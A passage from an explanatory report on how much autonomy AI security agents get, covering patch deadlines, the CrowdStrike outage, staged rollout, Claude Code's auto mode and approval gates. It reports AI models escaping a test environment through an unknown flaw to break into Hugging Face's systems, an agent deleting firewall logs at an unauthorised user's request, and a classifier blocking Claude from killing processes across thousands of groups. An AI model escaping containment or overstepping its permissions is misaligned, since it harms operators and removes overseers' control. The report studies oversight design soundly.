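- An attacker could fully automate the attack.
- A successful attack would give control of the system.

If a flaw meets all four criteria, an agency must fix it within three days and check whether anyone broke in beforehand, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines. Matching rules from FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, become mandatory the same day.

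The directive also gives agencies more time to fix some flaws. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, CISA examined one large agency and found that only 1% of its flaws had to be fixed in three days, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. One agency is too small a sample to rule out the concerns of Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws. He expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

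Existing patching data also fit his doubts. CISA officials cited a Verizon report which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the exploited list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and took a median of 43 days to do so. Cutting that to three days will probably require more automatic installation, at least on systems exposed to the internet.

CISA's reason for the change is that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance says attackers exploit 28.3% of published flaws within 24 hours. Attackers never use most published flaws, so this figure is plausible only as a share of the flaws they do exploit. A two-week deadline would still be far too slow for flaws exploited within a day.

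On 26 October, CISA added PHP2Shell to its list and gave agencies three days to patch it. It advised taking PHP systems offline if they couldn't be updated immediately. By then, some security companies had withdrawn claims of successful attacks, but CISA also counts failed attempts as exploitation. An agency may therefore face the shortest deadline before anyone has confirmed a successful attack.

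### When the update causes the outage

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software on Windows computers. The update was a small file of detection instructions, which customers' machines installed automatically. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the software expected 20 inputs, but the file made it read a twenty-first, past the end of the list. Because the software ran in the Windows kernel, the whole computer crashed.

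CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million machines by then. Many couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Under Zeltser's test, installing the file counted as a delete rather than a write, because the tool that installed it could no longer undo the installation.

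Many customers had a policy of running an older version of CrowdStrike's software in case a new one had faults. The policy didn't protect them because it covered the program but not the detection files. Defender's approval setting has a similar gap.

People prepared the CrowdStrike file, and no AI system decided to send it. But automatic installation carries the same risk whether a person or an AI system writes the update. An operator who turns on automatic updates approves every future update before seeing it.

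Pressure to patch quickly may cause smaller failures too. Outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US air traffic system and the National Security Agency (NSA) between 11 and 17 November 2026. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reports that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws found by AI. Officials gave no such explanation for the others, and the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked. The NSA case shows that hurried patching can take down an important system, but not how often this happens.

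### Staged rollout and rollback

Staged rollout limits the damage of a bad update without requiring a person to approve each installation. The supplier or operator first installs the update on a few machines, often its own, and watches for crashes and errors. If these stay below a threshold for a set time, the update goes to a larger group, and eventually to everyone. Otherwise, the rollout stops. CrowdStrike adopted this method for its detection files after the 2024 outage and gave customers more control over when the files arrive.

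An automatic update that stops at a fixed error rate is L3. CrowdStrike's 2024 update was closer to L4, since it went to everyone at once and people dealt with the results afterwards. It crashed 8.5 million machines. If the update had gone to only 1% of those machines for two hours, it would have crashed about 85,000.

The price of waiting is that the remaining machines stay vulnerable. For a machine outside the first group, let a be the probability that an attacker uses the flaw to break in during the wait, and A the loss if that happens. Let b be the probability that the update has a fault that the first group would reveal, and B the loss from installing it. Waiting is cheaper when

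aA < bB

If one update in 1,000 is faulty and a faulty update does as much damage as a break-in, waiting a day is worthwhile when fewer than one in 1,000 unpatched machines would be broken into that day. That is probably true of most flaws on an ordinary day. On 21 October nobody could estimate the chance of a break-in for PHP2Shell, but an operator who took a site offline reduced it almost to zero and could then test the update before installing it.

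The size of the first group also affects which faults a trial reveals. The CrowdStrike fault crashed Windows machines so reliably that almost any group of them would have revealed it. But a fault that affects one machine in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in a group of 100, and a 95% chance would require about 3,000 machines. The machines also have to resemble the rest, since a trial on office laptops reveals little about a factory's servers.

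A three-day deadline gives an agency time to install a fix in stages. It could update 1% of its servers in the morning, 10% by evening if nothing breaks, and the rest the next day. It would then have a day left to deal with failures.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, is less useful for a security fix than for other updates. It gets a broken service running again but also brings back the flaw, which attackers may know about by then. An operator who rolls back therefore needs other protection, such as blocking outside access to the server. CISA said web application firewalls, which filter requests before they reach a site, might protect PHP systems for a time. PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard said updating was the only real remedy.

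Neither method can detect a patch that installs smoothly but leaves part of the flaw in place. PHP's emergency fix for PHP2Shell was such a patch, even though experienced developers had worked on it for weeks. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 19 November that PHP's developers had fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from that incomplete fix. A server with the incomplete fix would have run normally at every stage of a rollout, so only someone who examined or attacked the patched code could have found the mistake.

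## The dispute over approving each action

The incomplete PHP2Shell fix showed that human review does not guarantee a correct result. Critics of approval gates argue that requiring a person to approve every action slows the defence and catches few mistakes. Supporters reply that AI agents are inconsistent, that attackers can mislead them, and that someone has to answer for the damage when the agents are wrong.

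### Attacks that outpace approval

Darktrace uses the speed argument to promote its autonomous mode, and Microsoft acts on it by letting Defender contain attacks without human approval. CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report measures speed by breakout time, the interval between when an intruder first gains access to one computer and when they move to another. The average for criminal intrusions was 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024, and the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells faster response, so it has a commercial interest in these figures.

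AI may shorten these times further. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), attackers now build AI models into their workflows to automate reconnaissance and develop tools. In July, the Directorate (2026) described an OpenAI test in which models went beyond their intended test environment, exploiting a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and then getting into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

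An average of 29 minutes leaves time for a person to respond. An analyst who answers within five minutes can stop a typical intruder from spreading if the alert comes early. At night, with nobody on duty, an approval request might wait eight hours. Automation may also be too slow for the fastest intruders. Defender took 128 seconds after the first detection to isolate the computer at QNET, so an intruder who needed only 27 seconds would already have spread. The speed argument is therefore strongest for organisations that can't staff a SOC around the clock.

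It also applies mainly to containment. Closing a harmless alert a few minutes sooner saves an analyst's time but doesn't stop an attack. The PHP2Shell fix took 71 days from report to release, and removing a final approval would hardly have shortened that.

### What 1,053 testers let through

The best evidence that people approve too readily comes from software development. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

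In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a program called a classifier checks each action and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the two methods. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also put the same commands through the classifier.

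| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic gives the 800, the 6 and the totals for refused and blocked commands, and the other numbers follow from them. The testers would have added little to the classifier. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. Those six are 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

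Fatigue explains only part of this, because testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%.

The experiment is limited because the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic's account also omits how often the classifier blocked safe commands, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones. The programmer Simon Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. Apollo Research, a safety company that Anthropic engaged, tested the classifier on harder cases designed to defeat it. The classifier missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

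Data from ordinary use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which would be reasonable if 97% of the commands were safe. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

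Frequent prompts also lead people to turn off the checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. A company that requires approval for every command may therefore end up with less oversight than one that rarely asks for approval.

People seem to pay more attention when they have a bigger decision to make. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that users read the plans. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports a similar pattern in an earlier Anthropic study, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual.

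### From coding agents to security teams

Like the testers, a SOC analyst who approves containment requests all day sees mostly correct requests that look much alike. But approving requests is part of the analyst's job, whereas a permission prompt interrupts a developer who is trying to do something else. The analyst's training and responsibility for the network might raise the catch rate well above 13.6%.

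Wrong containments are harder to spot, however, than a command that deletes a database, which looks dangerous as written. A request to isolate a laptop looks the same whether or not the laptop is compromised, so the analyst has to examine the evidence. An automatic classifier has the same problem. Anthropic's classifier stopped Claude from killing processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs at once because the scale of the command was visible, but it would have no such clue that a verdict of "malicious" was false. The 89% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier would catch wrong containments.

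The testers' result does change the earlier calculation for containment, which assumed an approver who is always right. With the same p (precision), C (the cost of a wrong containment) and D (the damage done by waiting), and an approver who catches only a share c of the wrong requests, acting at once is cheaper when

C / D < p / (c(1 − p))

If c is 13.6%, the limit rises from 99 to about 730 at 99% precision, and from 1 to about 7 at 50% precision, because waiting then prevents far fewer mistakes. Nobody has published c for SOC analysts, but a team could measure its own by adding a few deliberately wrong requests to the queue, as the vendor did with the testers, and making sure none takes effect.

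The experiment is a good argument against asking for approval fifty times a day, but a weak one against asking twice a week about something serious. Anthropic makes a similar distinction and still recommends that people themselves review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Verdicts that change between runs

Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, objects that an AI agent's verdicts vary between runs, so it may judge an alert malicious on Monday and harmless on Tuesday with no change in the evidence. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA and four other government agencies, also warns that agents may act differently even when prompts appear identical. It attributes this to randomness in the model, differences in the rest of the model's input, and changes in the environment.

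This matters most for a team that wants to grant an agent autonomy based on its good record. A playbook that handled an alert correctly last month will do the same with an identical alert today. An agent could fail on a case it has already handled well, so its record shows only how often it has been right.

Running the agent several times can reduce the variation. Suppose an agent recognises a certain attack in 90% of runs. If it investigates three times and the majority decides, the chance of a miss falls from 10% to 2.8%. At AIDA's price of 11 cents per alert, this would cost 33 cents. The 2.8% figure holds only if the runs fail independently, but the agents in ALERT-BENCH tended to repeat the same mistake, treating an empty search as a sign of safety, in which case all three runs would agree on the wrong answer.

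People also disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgments, so an agent's inconsistency alone doesn't justify having a person approve every verdict, though it does justify sending an analyst the alerts on which its runs give different verdicts. Hostile text in logs or email can also mislead an agent, and an approver who reads only the agent's summary may be misled too.

### Who answers for the damage

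If an agent shuts down a hospital's booking system by mistake, the hospital will want to know who was responsible. With an approval gate, the answer is simple because somebody approved the action. Without one, the cause may be hard to find. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case in which several agents plan, look up information and act in turn. Each agent makes a small part of the decision and keeps its own logs, so it is hard to tell which one caused the error. Agents also vary between runs, so repeating the task may not reproduce the error.

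But requiring approval can make people accountable for actions they don't really control. An analyst who approves 200 requests in a shift and misses a bad one is formally responsible, even though few people could do the task well as the organisation designed it. The Linux kernel's rule is fairer because the person who signs off an AI-assisted patch takes responsibility for it but has time to read it first.

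Accountability requires a named person and a reliable record, and neither depends on approving each action. An administrator who lets an agent isolate workstations within set limits could be accountable for every isolation within them, which gives the administrator a reason to set them carefully. This arrangement works less well when the vendor sets the default, as Microsoft does with attack disruption, because the customer's administrator may never have decided to allow the action.

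### What governments and standards bodies ask for

The joint guidance from CISA and its partners covers how to secure AI agents but has no section on using them for defence. In the example closest to defensive use, an agent that installs security patches also deletes the firewall logs, because a user with no authority over the logs asks it to and its permissions allow it.

It advises requiring human approval for high-impact actions and limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The system's designers or operators must decide when approval is necessary and may not leave that decision to the agent, so an agent couldn't avoid approval by rating its own action as low-risk.

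Read literally, the guidance would stop an agent from isolating an important server without human approval. It may not apply to Defender's automatic containment, because it deals primarily with agents built on large language models, whereas Defender's models only choose from a fixed list of responses. Wrongly isolating a server would do the same damage in either case, so a customer who wants to follow the guidance's intent has to decide whether to require approval based on the action, regardless of how the software works.

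In its July statement on the OpenAI test, the Australian Signals Directorate called agentic AI a potential "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". But it wants approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, a way to interrupt agents, and autonomy that increases only as confidence grows.

The fullest official treatment of AI used for defence is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, divide the subject into three areas: securing AI systems, defending with AI, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Their advice on defence includes several points about autonomy:

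- A person is responsible for an AI system's actions, and the organisation assigns responsibility for automated blocking in particular.
- Human checks and confidence thresholds determine whether an output is reliable enough to act on.
- The team measures precision, recall and how often people override the AI.
- The organisation decides in advance when to roll back an AI component.

The override rate is a useful addition, because a rate near zero could mean either that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking. The draft does not set a threshold or list the actions that need approval. It mentions "automated lock down" among the opportunities, but its entries on incident response mostly describe AI as recommending containment steps. Both a vendor arguing for L3 and a cautious customer arguing for L1 could cite the draft.

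NIST released the draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST's summary of a workshop held that month lists ideas for more specific, risk-based guidance among the themes. In mid-November the agency was still reviewing comments, according to its *Cyber SI Profile* page. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains that "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the US government has adopted in place of "artificial intelligence". The new name does not limit the profile to more powerful systems.

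NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, rather than those that use agents for defence. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. One of its ten voluntary practices is to verify and strengthen containment of the agent itself before it resumes work. A SOC could do the same with a defensive agent that has exceeded its limits.

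### Approval by class of action

Zeltser's matrix and the joint guidance both support a position between requiring approval for every action and requiring it for none. Under this approach, a team requires approval only for the most harmful classes of action and enforces the other limits outside the model. Each grant of autonomy ends when it expires or when the team withdraws it after serious errors.

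A security team might let an agent that responds to stolen passwords disable up to ten ordinary accounts an hour but require approval for administrators' accounts. The agent has no standing permission to disable anything. For each account, it sends a request to a separate policy service, which checks the type of account, the number already disabled that hour and whether the team's authorization is still valid. If the request passes, the service issues a credential that works for that one action and expires within minutes. For an administrator's account, the service first waits for a person to approve the request. Because the service enforces the limit, the agent can't disable an eleventh ordinary account within the hour, regardless of what it has read or how it reasons.

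The analyst now sees perhaps two requests a week, which removes much of the fatigue. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest requiring several agents to agree before a moderate-risk action, and requiring both their agreement and a person's approval before a high-stakes one. If the agents all run on similar models, having several of them is a weaker check than it seems.

Demoting an agent after errors is less reliable than it sounds, because serious errors are rare. Suppose an agent acts 50 times a quarter and loses its autonomy after two mistakes. An agent with a true error rate of 4% would keep its autonomy in about 40% of quarters. The team might be happy to keep an agent with an error rate of 1%, but that agent would lose its autonomy in about 9% of quarters. The rule also counts only the mistakes that someone notices, so wrongly closed alerts would rarely trigger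 it.

Class limits can also fail when individually permitted actions combine to cause harm. Disabling ten accounts an hour affects few people in a company of 5,000, but it could stop payroll if those ten people are the only ones who can run it. A numerical limit therefore has to be paired with a list of critical accounts, and somebody has to keep that list up to date.

### Actions that are both urgent and irreversible

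The middle position works well when an action is urgent but easy to undo, such as isolating a laptop, or irreversible but not urgent, such as deleting old records. It offers no clear guidance for actions that are both urgent and irreversible.

Sometimes a team can replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. If ransomware is already encrypting a server's files, cutting the server off the network won't stop it. Killing the program will, but this destroys the evidence in its memory and perhaps the key needed to recover the files. Suspending the program stops the encryption and keeps the memory. An agent could suspend the program without approval and leave the decision to kill it to an analyst.

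Other cases have no such substitute. Suppose a laptop full of medical records appears to have been stolen and connects to the internet for two minutes, which is an agent's only chance to erase it remotely. If a doctor is actually using the laptop from a hotel, erasing it destroys whatever she hadn't backed up. The joint guidance makes no exception for emergencies and recommends that an agent stop and consult a person when it is uncertain. Stopping is usually safe for an office assistant, but here it could expose the records.

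In principle, under the containment formula, the agent should erase the laptop whenever theft is more likely than not, if a mistaken erasure and a leak would be equally harmful and a person would decide correctly but too late. But it is hard to know how far to trust the agent's estimate of that likelihood. An organisation with three such cases a year would have 30 after ten years. Even if the agent had been right in all 30, its true precision could still be as low as about 90%, at 95% confidence. The team would also have replaced the model many times by then, and would have to reconsider how far to trust its estimates after each significant change.

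Organisations can approve some actions in advance. When an employee reports a laptop stolen, a manager can authorise the agent to erase it the next time it connects. The agent then acts within seconds on a decision that a person made without time pressure. This works only if someone foresaw the situation and noticed the theft. For an attack nobody anticipated, the organisation still has to choose beforehand between an agent that may destroy something by mistake and one that may wait too long.
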